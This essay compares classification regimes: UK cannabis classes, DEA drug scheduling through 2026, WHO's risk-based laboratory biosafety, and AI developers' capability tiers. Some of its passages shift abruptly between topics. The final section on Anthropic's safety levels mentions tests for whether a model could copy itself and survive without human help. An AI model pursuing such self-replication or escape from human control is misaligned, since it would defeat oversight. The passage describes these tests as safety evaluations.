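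The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* is clearer in its recommendation than in its verdict on masks. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, recommends that future guidance cover every plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule one out. No government had responded by August 2026.

### British cannabis goes down a class and back up

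Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts illegal drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. The British schedules, which made heroin easier to study than cannabis, are a separate system that governs medical and scientific use. The Act also created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The home secretary must consult the council before changing a drug's class but doesn't have to follow its advice.

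Cannabis started in Class B. In 2001 the home secretary, David Blunkett, proposed moving it to Class C, partly so that police could concentrate on drugs such as heroin. The council agreed in 2002 that cannabis was less harmful than other Class B drugs such as amphetamine, and the move took effect in January 2004. The maximum sentence for possession fell from five years to two. The maximum for supply stayed at fourteen years because Parliament raised the penalty for supplying any Class C drug at the same time.

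In 2005 Blunkett's successor, Charles Clarke, asked the council to reconsider cannabis's classification, because several studies had linked the drug to psychosis and strong herbal cannabis, known as skunk, was replacing imported resin. The council advised keeping it in Class C, and Clarke accepted. In 2007 Gordon Brown's new government asked the council for advice a third time. That July a review by Moore and colleagues in *The Lancet* found that people who had ever used cannabis were about 40% more likely to develop psychotic symptoms or illness, and that the most frequent users had roughly double the risk.

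The council reported in 2008 that cannabis probably contributed to psychotic illness but that the link was weak. Studies of cannabis users can't easily separate the drug's effect from other differences between users and non-users. General practice records also showed no rise in schizophrenia to match the earlier growth in cannabis use. Most council members again favoured Class C.

Jacqui Smith, then home secretary, overruled them in May 2008. She pointed out that skunk made up about 80% of the cannabis police seized on the street, up from an estimated 30% in 2002, and that nobody knew its long-term effects. She argued that the government should err on the side of caution where there was a serious problem and doubt about the harm. Senior police officers supported her. Cannabis returned to Class B in January 2009.

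Smith argued for a conservative default, which was reasonable because skunk was newer than most of the research on cannabis. But the argument also depended on a higher class reducing use, and survey figures gave little support for that. The share of adults under 60 in England and Wales who had used cannabis in the past year fell from about 11% to under 8% while it was in Class C, and was below 7% in the first full year after the return to Class B. Use was falling under both classes, so the figures don't show much effect from either.

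### Ranking drugs by harm

In 2007, during the dispute over cannabis, David Nutt, Leslie King, William Saulsbury and Colin Blakemore published *Development of a rational scale to assess the harm of drugs of potential misuse* in *The Lancet*, an attempt to make the whole classification more systematic. Addiction psychiatrists and a second panel with expertise ranging from chemistry to policing scored 20 drugs from 0 to 3 on nine kinds of harm, covering physical damage, dependence and effects on society. Each drug's overall score was the average of its nine scores.

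Critics objected that a plain average counts every kind of harm equally. Nutt, King and Lawrence Phillips addressed this in *Drug harms in the UK* (2010) by using multicriteria decision analysis. A group of experts met for a day and scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others. On each criterion, they gave the most harmful drug 100 and scored the others in proportion. They then weighted the criteria by comparing how much the difference between the most harmful drug and no harm mattered on each one. A drug's total was the weighted sum of its scores.

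| Drug | British class in 2010 | Rank of 20 in 2007 | Score out of 100 in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | None | 5 | 72 |
| Heroin | A | 1 | 55 |
| Powder cocaine | A | 2 | 27 |
| Tobacco | None | 9 | 26 |
| Cannabis | B | 11 | 20 |
| Ecstasy | A | 18 | 9 |
| LSD | A | 14 | 7 |

Neither ranking matched the legal classes. Ecstasy and LSD were in Class A but ranked near the bottom of both lists, while alcohol, which was legal, ranked as the most harmful drug in 2010. The rankings are less useful for deciding whether cannabis belonged in Class B or Class C, because the method doesn't define which scores correspond to each class.

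The economist Jonathan Caulkins and two colleagues argued in the journal *Addiction* in 2011 that a single ranking is the wrong basis for drug laws. Alcohol scored 72 points, 46 of them for harm to others, partly because so many people drink. A drug that few people take can score low overall and still be very dangerous to each of them. The law may be one reason few people take it, so legalising it could raise its score. The same circularity affected the DEA's use of cannabis surveys, although there it favoured strict control. Nutt and his co-authors acknowledged that availability and legal status affect many of the harms they scored.

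The choice of experts is another weakness. Most of the 2010 group belonged to a committee that Nutt had founded, and like-minded specialists meeting for one day could share blind spots. Still, the method made every score and weight visible, so a critic could change one and see how the result changed, which nobody could do with the Misuse of Drugs Act.

Nutt had founded the committee after losing his post as chair of the Advisory Council, which he had held since late 2008. In a lecture published in October 2009, he criticised the decision on cannabis. He estimated that the government would have to stop about 5,000 young men from ever using the drug to prevent one case of schizophrenia. He also repeated that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and accused Smith of distorting the research. Her successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October, saying that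 Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other council members resigned within a fortnight. In 2010 the government issued principles that protect its scientific advisers' freedom to speak publicly.

### Why cannabis was easier to move

Smith could reverse the cannabis downgrade because the law gave the final decision to ministers and Parliament. She had to ask the council's opinion, but she didn't need its agreement or a finding that cannabis met a fixed standard. The change took about eighteen months from the government's request for advice. The DEA, by contrast, had to wait four years for the health department's binding advice, which kept hydrocodone in Schedule III. It couldn't use an emergency listing in the meantime. Congress had made the advice binding to stop the DEA from controlling drugs too readily, but in this case the requirement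 protected a lenient placement.

Ministers' freedom made the British system faster but not more accurate. Moving hydrocodone up took ten times as long as moving cannabis back up, even though the case for it was stronger. If the council was right about cannabis, reversing the downgrade was a mistake.

The burden of stricter rules also mattered. Returning cannabis to Class B took nothing away from lawful users, whereas moving hydrocodone to a stricter schedule affected millions of patients and their doctors and pharmacists. Respirators for every COVID-19 ward would have required stock that Britain didn't have, and staff to check that each mask fitted its wearer.

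Officials also reversed the burden of proof on masks. In January 2020 nobody knew how the virus spread, so staff wore respirators. After March, those who wanted respirators had to show that airborne spread was significant, and for two years the committee was not persuaded. Nobody had set a date for reviewing the switch or said what evidence would reverse it. By contrast, NIH's recombinant DNA rules had a standing procedure for revision from 1979.

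## 2018 to 2026: emergency drug listings and the partial rescheduling of cannabis

When a dangerous drug isn't in any schedule yet, the DEA can act much faster than it did on hydrocodone. It can use the emergency power it used on MDMA in 1985, which requires only 30 days' notice. In June 2026, for example, the DEA (2026) gave notice that it would list O-desmethyltramadol, a chemical relative of the painkiller tramadol, no earlier than 24 July.

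The Congressional Research Service (2023) explains that an emergency order can place a drug only in Schedule I. The order lasts two years, or three at most, and the DEA must complete the ordinary scheduling process before it expires to keep the drug controlled.

Emergency listings can only place a drug in Schedule I, so they are a poor fit for a drug with a lawful use. Xylazine is a sedative that vets use and dealers now mix into street drugs. An emergency listing would have put it among drugs with no accepted medical use. The DEA instead asked the health department for an ordinary evaluation, and the FDA took three years to send its recommendation, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026). The DEA still hadn't finished its own review in spring 2026.

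### Listing a whole class of fentanyl relatives

By 2018 illicit chemists were making small changes to the fentanyl molecule to produce opioids that were not in any schedule. The DEA could list each one after it turned up, but by then the chemists could have moved on to another. In February 2018 the DEA used its emergency power to place all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I at once. It defined the class by chemical structure, as GAO explains in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), so the listing covered compounds that nobody had tested or even made.

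Officials needed more time to evaluate this class of drugs than the two-year limit assumes. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) reports that the DEA waited until April 2019 to ask the health department to start its evaluations. The department sent the first ones in July 2020, five months after the original two years had run out. Congress repeatedly extended the listing, the last time to 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*. In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act made the listing permanent.

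One argument for class-wide listing is the size of the class. FDA officials told GAO that it might contain nearly 24 million compounds, depending on which changes to the molecule qualify a compound for inclusion. Between 2020 and 2025, the DEA needed health department evaluations for 95 substances of all kinds, or about 16 a year. At that rate, evaluating 24 million compounds would take about 1.5 million years.

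That figure exaggerates the problem, because officials would need to evaluate only the compounds that people make and sell. Speed is a better argument for listing a whole class. A new opioid can kill people while officials are still studying it, and a class listing covers it from the first sale. Prosecutors also need to show only that a compound fits the definition of the class, instead of proving in each case that it meets the legal test for an analogue.

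The main objection is that a similar structure doesn't guarantee a similar effect. The DEA made that assumption in 1985 when it listed two relatives of fentanyl that it later judged essentially inactive. A small change in structure can even reverse a drug's effect. Naloxone, the standard antidote to an opioid overdose, is a modified form of the opioid oxymorphone.

Research organisations told GAO in 2021 that courts might convict people over substances later found to have little or no potential for abuse. Criminal justice groups objected to the penalties and feared that applying them to a whole class of drugs would widen racial disparities in sentencing. Under the 2025 law, trafficking 100 grams or more of a fentanyl analogue carries a minimum sentence of ten years. The weight includes whatever the drug is mixed with, so 100 grams of powder containing only a trace of an analogue can trigger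 the minimum.

Nobody knows what share of the fentanyl-related class is harmless, because chemists have never made most of it. A conservative default is therefore easy to defend, especially given how lethal fentanyl is. The permanent listing is harder to defend than the temporary one, because the 2018 order had a deadline that gave officials a reason to evaluate the compounds. Congress can schedule a drug without a scientific evaluation, and it did so here. A compound that proves harmless can now leave Schedule I only through the ordinary process or another statute. The same law also made Schedule I research easier, which may help scientists identify the harmless compounds.

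### A narrower emergency listing

The DEA (2026) used the emergency power more selectively on 1 July 2026, when it announced that it intended to list 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and three related substances (mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15 and MGM-16). 7-OH is an opioid that occurs in small amounts in kratom, a plant sold as a supplement, and manufacturers also make it synthetically for much stronger products. The health department had already confirmed that all four, counting only the synthetic form of 7-OH, are highly prone to abuse and that medicine has no accepted use for them.

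The plan does not cover the kratom plant or other products made from it if they contain little enough 7-OH, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026). Nutritional Outlook's *DEA to Temporarily Schedule 7-OH and Other Compounds Found in Kratom* (2026) puts the threshold at 0.05% of dry weight for plant material and at 0.05% or one milligram for extracts, edibles and pills. The health department also asked the public whether scientific data supported this threshold or a different one, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *DEA moves to schedule synthetic kratom compound*.

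A threshold like this limits over-classification because people can still sell or study ordinary kratom without Schedule I controls. But the DEA could write one only because it knew which products it wanted to exempt. In 2018, it had no comparable way to separate harmless fentanyl-related substances from lethal ones.

### A new test for medical use

An emergency order can put a drug into Schedule I within weeks. Congress placed cannabis there in 1970. The current attempt to move it out began in October 2022, when President Biden asked the health department and the Justice Department to review its placement, and was still unfinished four years later.

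The health department recommended Schedule III on 29 August 2023. To decide whether cannabis had an accepted medical use, it set aside the DEA's five-part test from 1992 and asked two questions, which Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026) describes:

- Do licensed practitioners in state-authorised programmes recognise a widespread, current medical use?
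- Is there some credible scientific support for at least one such use?

This is close to Judge Young's 1988 standard, which relied on doctors' acceptance of the drug. It suits a country where forty states have legalised medical cannabis, and it avoids making a drug's schedule depend on trials that the schedule obstructs. But state politicians decide whether a programme exists, and doctors can be wrong about what works. The second question is meant to catch such errors, though "some credible" support is much weaker evidence than the controlled trials the DEA had required.

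The timing is also awkward, because the department knew which drug it would judge when it wrote the test. It adopted and used the test in the same year, after the president had asked for a review. The DEA had done something similar in 1988, when it published new criteria for medical use while deciding what to do about MDMA.

The department also changed how it judged abuse, and its findings appear in the Drug Enforcement Administration's April 2026 order. Cannabis was still the illicit drug that Americans used most, and 30% of people who used it nonmedically did so on at least 20 days a month. But the department gave more weight to users' health outcomes than to how many people used the drug or how often. Cannabis ranked at or near the bottom for overdose deaths, and for emergency visits and hospital stays even after adjusting for the number of users. Heroin, oxycodone and cocaine usually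 ranked at the top. Withdrawal from cannabis resembled withdrawal from tobacco and was milder than withdrawal from alcohol.

In 2001 the DEA treated the large number of cannabis users as strong evidence of high abuse potential. The department's newer method better distinguishes how dangerous a drug is from how widely it is used, but it doesn't produce a schedule by itself. The department acknowledged that its rankings of harm often didn't match the comparison drugs' existing schedules.

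In April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the DEA's approach to medical use was impermissibly narrow, and that passing the health department's two-part test was enough. It also concluded that the health department's advice binds the DEA until the DEA opens formal rulemaking. After that, the DEA owes the advice "significant deference" but makes the final decision.

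The office also rejected the DEA's earlier treaty argument. It concluded that placing cannabis in Schedule III would satisfy the 1961 drug treaty if the DEA added further restrictions.

In May 2024 Attorney General Merrick Garland proposed moving cannabis to Schedule III, and the DEA announced a hearing that August. In January 2025 the judge halted the hearing while the DEA's administrator considered a procedural appeal. The process then stalled until December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Attorney General to complete the rescheduling.

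### One plant in two schedules

The Acting Attorney General responded in April 2026 with an order that rescheduled only part of the cannabis supply. It took effect on 28 April.

| Form of cannabis | Schedule under the order |
|---|---|
| FDA-approved medicines containing cannabis | III |
| Cannabis in any form under a state medical licence | III |
| Other cannabis, including bulk material for making approved medicines | I |
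| Synthetic THC, apart from medicines that had already left Schedule I | I |
| Hemp (cannabis with very little THC) | None |

The FDA has never approved the cannabis plant itself for any condition, so in practice the partial rescheduling mostly affects state-licensed businesses. They can use a faster route to DEA registration and are no longer subject to a tax rule that denies ordinary business deductions to anyone trading in Schedule I or II drugs.

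The legal basis for moving cannabis to Schedule III was a treaty that the DEA had cited for decades as an obstacle to doing so. If a treaty requires the United States to control a drug, the Controlled Substances Act lets the Attorney General choose the schedule he thinks best carries out the treaty, without the usual findings or procedures. The DEA had used this provision in 2018 to put approved medicines containing cannabidiol, a cannabis compound, in Schedule V.

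This shortcut avoided the hearing, but it may be vulnerable in court. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit held that the DEA must still consult the health department when more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty. The Acting Attorney General read the statute differently, and added that the health department's 2023 advice met the requirement anyway. Under the order's terms, if a court strikes down one part, the others remain in effect.

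The treaty is also a reason that unlicensed bulk cannabis stayed in Schedule I. It requires limits on how much cannabis growers produce, and the American quota rules already cover Schedule I, so leaving bulk cannabis there kept those limits in force without new legislation. State-licensed growers have to meet the treaty's quota requirements separately, and importers and exporters of the rescheduled products still need permits.

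The same cannabis flower can now be in Schedule III at a licensed medical dispensary and in Schedule I at an unlicensed shop. Its schedule depends on whether a state inspects the supplier and tracks the stock, and whether a doctor has checked that the patient qualifies, rather than on pharmacology. That is a reasonable basis for different duties, because diversion and misuse depend partly on how people supply a drug, but it makes the schedule a poor guide to the plant's hazard.

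The partial rescheduling also gives businesses that now sell recreational cannabis a tax incentive to seek state medical licences. If they do, the use of those licences could expand, as the exception for hydrocodone combinations did. Congress has also narrowed the legal definition of hemp. From 12 November 2026, the limit on THC in hemp counts all forms of THC, not only the main one, so some products previously outside the Act become cannabis in law without any change in their contents.

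### The hearing on the rest of the plant

The question of whether to move all cannabis to Schedule III went before a DEA administrative law judge again, and the judge heard witnesses in June and July 2026. The DEA, which had repeatedly refused petitions, now defended the move. *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) reports that the outside participants the agency admitted were opponents.

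The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), from an outlet that opposes the change, highlights two witnesses. The FDA official who oversaw the cannabis review acknowledged that the agency had set the five-part test aside for a looser one. A DEA pharmacologist then testified that cannabis fails every scientific test the DEA uses to establish medical use. Neither statement is very surprising, since cannabis had failed all five parts in 2016 and the department had openly adopted a different test in 2023. The testimony would matter more to a court that still thought the five-part test was right. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion can't settle which test is right for the courts, because they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

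The GAO published an audit of drug scheduling on 23 September 2026. Six days later, at the request of three opponents of rescheduling, Chief Administrative Law Judge Derek Julius paused the marijuana rescheduling hearing for two weeks to decide whether to admit the audit as evidence. The DEA did not object to admitting the audit, but the opponents also wanted new testimony and internal documents (Angell, 2026, *DEA Is OK With Including New Report In Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing*). By 6 November both sides had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). Like Young in the 1980s, Julius can only recommend an outcome.

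### What the auditors found

GAO examined the 208 substances on which the DEA took scheduling action from 2020 to 2025 and interviewed DEA and FDA officials. The law required the DEA to get a health department evaluation for 95 of them, and it did so every time. By the end of the study, the DEA had published final decisions on 84 of the 95 substances, and all 84 matched the department's recommendations. The Drug Report and Hasse, who writes for the cannabis magazine High Times, disagree about rescheduling but report the same number of matches.

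Perfect agreement could mean that the DEA respects the department's science, as Congress intended, or that the department rarely challenges the DEA, as in the Act's first years. To tell which, auditors would have to count how often the department's advice changed the DEA's plans.

The count also leaves out unfinished cases, where serious disagreement is most likely. Eleven of the 95 substances had no final decision. Hydrocodone combinations spent years in Schedule III while the two agencies disagreed, and for most of that time an audit like this one would not have recorded a mismatch. The full rescheduling of cannabis, which the agencies disagreed over most strongly, still has no final decision.

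The other 113 substances, more than half the total, reached the DEA's list of actions by routes that don't require the department's evaluation, such as emergency listing and treaty orders. Congress divided scheduling power so that scientists could restrain the police, but that restraint is weaker when the DEA can choose a different procedure. *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* goes further and argues that agencies and courts have given authority over drugs to the wrong department.

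GAO mainly criticized both agencies for not writing down how their staff should do the work. The DEA had no policies or procedures for evaluating or scheduling substances. Its officials replied that the statute is clear and that their scientists have advanced degrees. FDA officials answered that every evaluation is different and that staff learn from one another through "person to person training". The FDA consults the National Institute on Drug Abuse on scheduling, but their agreement was more than forty years old and named offices that no longer exist. GAO warned that these gaps could make future decisions inconsistent, and the agencies accepted its recommendations.

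The FDA also told GAO that it had never defined "potential for abuse", a criterion for every schedule. Officials rely on "professional judgment" instead. Their judgment probably works well enough for a new opioid that behaves like heroin, because scientists can compare the two. The officials said this approach causes difficulty with drugs such as xylazine, which don't closely resemble anything already in the schedules.

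GAO made no finding about cannabis, but opponents seized on FDA officials' comments on the two-part test. The officials called the test "an additional framework" that had not replaced other methods, and described FDA approval as the most straightforward way to prove medical use. The Drug Report took this to mean that the test was never the standard. That overstates what the officials said. They described the test as one way among others to establish medical use, which is consistent with what the Office of Legal Counsel had concluded.

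In 2015, the health department recommended Schedule I for cannabis, which required it to find a high potential for abuse. In 2023, it found a lower potential under the same statutory phrase. It had better data on harm by then, but it also weighed the data differently. Because abuse potential has no written definition, it is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from the new evidence and how much from the new method.

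## 2020 to 2026: pathogen guidance moves from fixed lists to case-by-case assessment

In 2020 WHO stopped matching risk groups to biosafety levels and told laboratories to choose safeguards by assessing the pathogen, the planned work and the staff together. Six years later, the cannabis order also gave more weight to circumstances by tying the plant's schedule to its supplier.

### Why WHO separated the two scales

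WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) says the habit of inferring a biosafety level from a pathogen's risk group came from the manual's earlier editions. Even specialists made this inference; Morse, who helped design the American select agent rules, wrote in 2015 that a Risk Group 3 microbe requires biosafety level 3 (BSL-3).

A review of recent laboratory infections had found that human factors, rather than engineering failures, caused most of them, which gave WHO evidence that the risk depended on more than the microbe and the building. WHO concluded that even the best laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker". It also wanted guidance that poorer countries could afford to follow. Molecular tests had also reduced the amount of diagnostic work that involves growing large quantities of microbes.

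Under the new method, an assessor rates how likely the work is to expose someone or release the pathogen, and how bad the consequences would be. Together these ratings give an initial risk between very low and very high. The laboratory then adds controls until the remaining risk is acceptable, or doesn't do the work. WHO describes three sets of controls:

- *Core requirements* apply to all work with microbes and include staff training and good laboratory practice. WHO expects them to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic work.
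- *Heightened control measures* are additions aimed at whatever makes a particular task riskier.
- *Maximum containment measures* are for very high risks, and very few laboratories in the world can provide them.

According to the American Biological Safety Association's (ABSA) *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, heightened measures in the new scheme cover both BSL-2 and BSL-3, and maximum containment replaces BSL-4. WHO therefore no longer sets a fixed boundary between BSL-2 and BSL-3, where a laboratory used to need sealed walls and double doors. Anthropic made a similar change to its AI tiers in 2026.

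WHO illustrates the method with a pathogen that spreads through the air, infects people at a low dose and responds to treatment.

| Work with the pathogen | Initial risk | Controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on a patient's sample after staff have inactivated the pathogen | Very low | Core | Very low |
| Growing the pathogen to see which antibiotics work | Medium | Heightened | Low |
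| Similar work on a pathogen that no longer exists in the wild | Very high | Maximum | Medium |

The genetic test needs few controls because the pathogen being tested can no longer infect anyone. Growing live pathogen produces more of it, so an accident is both more likely and more serious. If the disease had been eradicated, an escape could bring it back. A single level for all work with this pathogen would be too strict for the test or too lenient for growing it.

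The change was smaller for American laboratories because NIH already allowed BSL-2 for some work with Risk Group 3 microbes. WHO still describes risk groups as one way for governments to write national rules, alongside lists of regulated pathogens and rules for particular activities.

### SARS-CoV-2 in the laboratory

WHO applied this kind of reasoning to SARS-CoV-2 before it released the new manual. Its provisional guidance of March 2020 allowed diagnostic work at BSL-2 as long as laboratories didn't grow the virus, and called for BSL-3 if they did.

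The European Union had to assign SARS-CoV-2 to a risk group because its list of risk groups is legally binding. National experts unanimously proposed group 3 on 27 April, according to Agence Europe. *Commission Directive (EU) 2020/739* (2020) placed the virus in that group on 3 June.

Trade unions and many members of the European Parliament wanted SARS-CoV-2 placed in group 4, as the French occupational safety body EUROGIP reported in *Coronavirus* (2020). They had a good argument from the wording of the law, because group 3 is for pathogens that usually have an effective vaccine or treatment, and the Commission acknowledged that SARS-CoV-2 had neither. The Commission based its decision on the virus's similarity to the SARS and MERS viruses, which were already in group 3. A parliamentary resolution against the decision failed by 35 votes to 5, with 15 abstentions (EUROGIP, 2020).

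Strict classification could have slowed testing just as hospitals needed more of it, so the Commission added a footnote that let laboratories run diagnostic tests at containment level 2, the European equivalent of BSL-2, but required level 3 for growing the virus. The footnote made WHO's distinction between tasks part of a binding list. The United Kingdom also placed the virus in group 3 for laboratory work, although in March it had removed COVID-19 from its list of high-consequence diseases for hospitals.

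American officials set a conservative default for SARS-CoV-2 and later relaxed it. In May 2020 CDC issued interim guidance calling for BSL-3, and NIH told biosafety committees to start from Risk Group 3. NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2* explains that the agency's permanent list puts coronaviruses in Risk Group 2 unless they are listed as exceptions, as SARS and MERS are. Without the interim guidance, SARS-CoV-2 would have started in the more lenient Risk Group 2 while it was still new and poorly understood.

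The two agencies withdrew the stricter guidance on 20 December 2024, according to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). An interagency working group had reviewed current knowledge of the virus, the population's immunity, and the available vaccines and treatments. The evidence clearly supported a change, but the interim classification had lasted more than four and a half years, and vaccines had been widely available in the United States for most of that time.

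Institutions still set different rules after the virus moved to group 2. For experiments in animals, UCLA required the animal version of BSL-2, while the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *ISMMS SARS-CoV-2 updated policy* (2025) kept the animal version of BSL-3. For growing the virus outside animals, both required BSL-2 with extra precautions. Their facilities or planned experiments may justify the different animal rules, but two committees could also judge the same risk differently.

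WHO had relaxed its guidance nine months before the American agencies. Its *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (2024) allows laboratories to culture widely circulating, well-understood strains at BSL-2 if a local assessment supports it. It keeps BSL-3 for culturing variants that worry health officials and new strains whose properties are not yet known. WHO still lists the matching biosafety levels beside its new categories, presumably because laboratories and national regulators continue to use them.

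### Why national lists disagree

The American Biological Safety Association (ABSA) has compared national classifications since at least the 1990s. The risk groups below come from its *Risk Groups* for viruses and its *Risk Groups* for bacteria (1998), which use national lists from 1995 to 1997.

| Pathogen | US (NIH) | Canada | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue virus | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
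| Monkeypox virus | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Murray Valley encephalitis virus | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

These disagreements can last for decades. In ABSA's online database, dengue is still in group 2 in the United States and Australia but group 3 in the EU, the UK and Switzerland.

One explanation is that a microbe's danger depends partly on where the laboratory is. WHO considers work on a microbe riskier in places where it doesn't normally circulate, because more of the population is likely to be susceptible. Murray Valley encephalitis virus circulates in Australia, which may be why Australia put it in a lower group than the others did. Tuberculosis occurs in all four places, so this can't explain why Australia put the bacterium that causes it in a lower group too.

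Economic and security concerns also affect national lists. *Strengthening Biosecurity in Iraq* gives the example of foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock. American officials treat it as a leading bioterrorism threat because an outbreak would be very costly to the country's cattle industry. The disease is already common in Iraq, which has a vaccination programme for it.

Governments also define their categories differently. NIH considers disease in healthy adults, while Canada includes the risk to animals. ABSA International's *Risk Group Database* records that Singapore separates some pathogens by whether someone could turn them into weapons. Two countries could therefore agree on all the facts about a microbe and still put it in different groups.

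Some apparent disagreements come from comparing different scales. For *Mycobacterium africanum*, which causes tuberculosis, ABSA lists a 2 from NIH and a 3 from the joint CDC and NIH biosafety manual. The 2 is a risk group and the 3 is a biosafety level, so they don't necessarily conflict.

WHO advises governments not to apply another country's classifications, because the resulting controls could be too weak or too strict. But drawing up a list from scratch takes expertise. Iraqi officials began theirs in 2014 by consulting American, European and other international lists.

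### The case for keeping a list

Case-by-case assessment is hardest for laboratories with the fewest resources. WHO acknowledges that some have too few staff, poor training or unreliable electricity. A fixed list lets these laboratories rely on the judgement of experts they could not hire, though their staff still need to know how to work safely.

Assessment also lets laboratories be lenient with themselves, because the people who want to do an experiment may be the ones who decide that it is safe enough. Beyond what national law requires, WHO leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. It says a laboratory must not accept more risk simply to avoid paying for safeguards, but it can't enforce this.

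Inspectors have a harder job too, because they have to judge whether a laboratory's reasoning was sound rather than look up the pathogen on a list and check for the required safeguards. Two good laboratories may also reach different answers. To address this, WHO recommends that laboratories use standard templates, record their reasons and review each assessment, usually once a year. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* goes further by proposing a structured method intended to lead different assessors to the same biosafety level.

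The same paper argues that tying biosafety levels to risk groups wastes resources on some work and leaves staff underprotected in other work. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* supports part of this claim, using records of past infections to argue that some lower-risk work with the bacteria that cause these diseases doesn't need a BSL-3 laboratory.

The EU and UK have kept binding lists but allow for some of these differences. The EU's introductory notes, reproduced in *Indicative list of activities* (2020), let a laboratory use less containment for a weakened strain if an assessment supports it. The notes also share NIH's rule that an unlisted microbe isn't automatically in group 1. European rules recorded in ABSA's 1990s tables put unassessed viruses already found in people in at least group 2 unless a government could prove they were unlikely to cause disease.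 Those rules also let governments waive some containment measures for particular work with certain group 3 microbes that don't normally spread through the air.

A binding list can still fall years behind. The EU added the SARS and MERS viruses to its list in October 2019, sixteen and seven years, respectively, after scientists identified them. It listed SARS-CoV-2 within months because the pandemic was urgent. The Commission promised then to review the placement "if necessary" as evidence and vaccines developed, but set no date.

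### Classifying the experiment

A microbe's risk group is a poor guide to what a scientist might turn it into. Some experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, and critics call the riskiest of these *dangerous gain-of-function research*. American policy on such experiments used to depend heavily on lists. According to NIH, the 2024 policy covered all select agents, all Risk Group 4 pathogens and most Risk Group 3 pathogens, with a further category for research involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Because the policy used risk groups, moving a pathogen to a lower group for reasons of laboratory safety could also reduce scrutiny of experiments that someone might misuse.

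In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that broadened the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and set deadlines for new restrictions. By September the deadlines had passed without a new policy, as the magazine Reason (2025) reported. In the meantime NIH published instructions for ending or suspending research that the order covered.

The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It replaces the 2024 policy and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for a second category called international research of concern (ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The definition of dangerous gain-of-function research covers seven outcomes, including easier spread and resistance to treatment (Clemson University, *New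 U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research.

Assessing experiments by their likely outcomes closes a gap in the lists, because an experiment can make a mild pathogen dangerous. But officials have to predict those outcomes, which is harder than looking up a pathogen's risk group. Scientists often run experiments because they don't know what will happen, so ASPR's description of the policy as a "single, clear standard" seems optimistic.

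The policy guards against laboratories judging their own work too leniently. Everyone involved, from the researcher to the funding agency, must review the project and attest that it isn't prohibited before work or funding can proceed. An independent body will also review potentially dangerous research. WHO's manual has no equivalent outside check unless a national government supplies one.

*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) quotes infectious disease experts who worry that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. ASPR answers that the policy doesn't prohibit developing essential vaccines and treatments. The policy's effect on preparedness will depend largely on how reviewers treat experiments that could help scientists design a vaccine but might also make a pathogen more dangerous.

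Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor computer-based biological research, which the policy doesn't ban, and advances in AI that bear on biology.

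## From 2023: AI developers and legislators write capability tiers

In 2023, three years after WHO stopped tying laboratory safeguards to a pathogen's risk group, AI developers began tying safeguards to a model's capabilities. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, with advice from ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI published its tiers in December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. ARC Evals later became METR, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies.

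### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on the American biosafety levels. ASL-1 is for models that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-2 is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving bioweapons information that is too unreliable to be useful. A model needs ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passes half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

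Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. Biosafety officials had an easier task because the pathogens in their highest level already existed, while nobody had built an ASL-4 model.

Each level has two sets of safeguards. Containment measures protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and must be in place before training continues. Deployment measures must be in place before anyone uses the model. At ASL-3, for example, outside experts would have to try and fail to get help with catastrophic misuse from the protected model.

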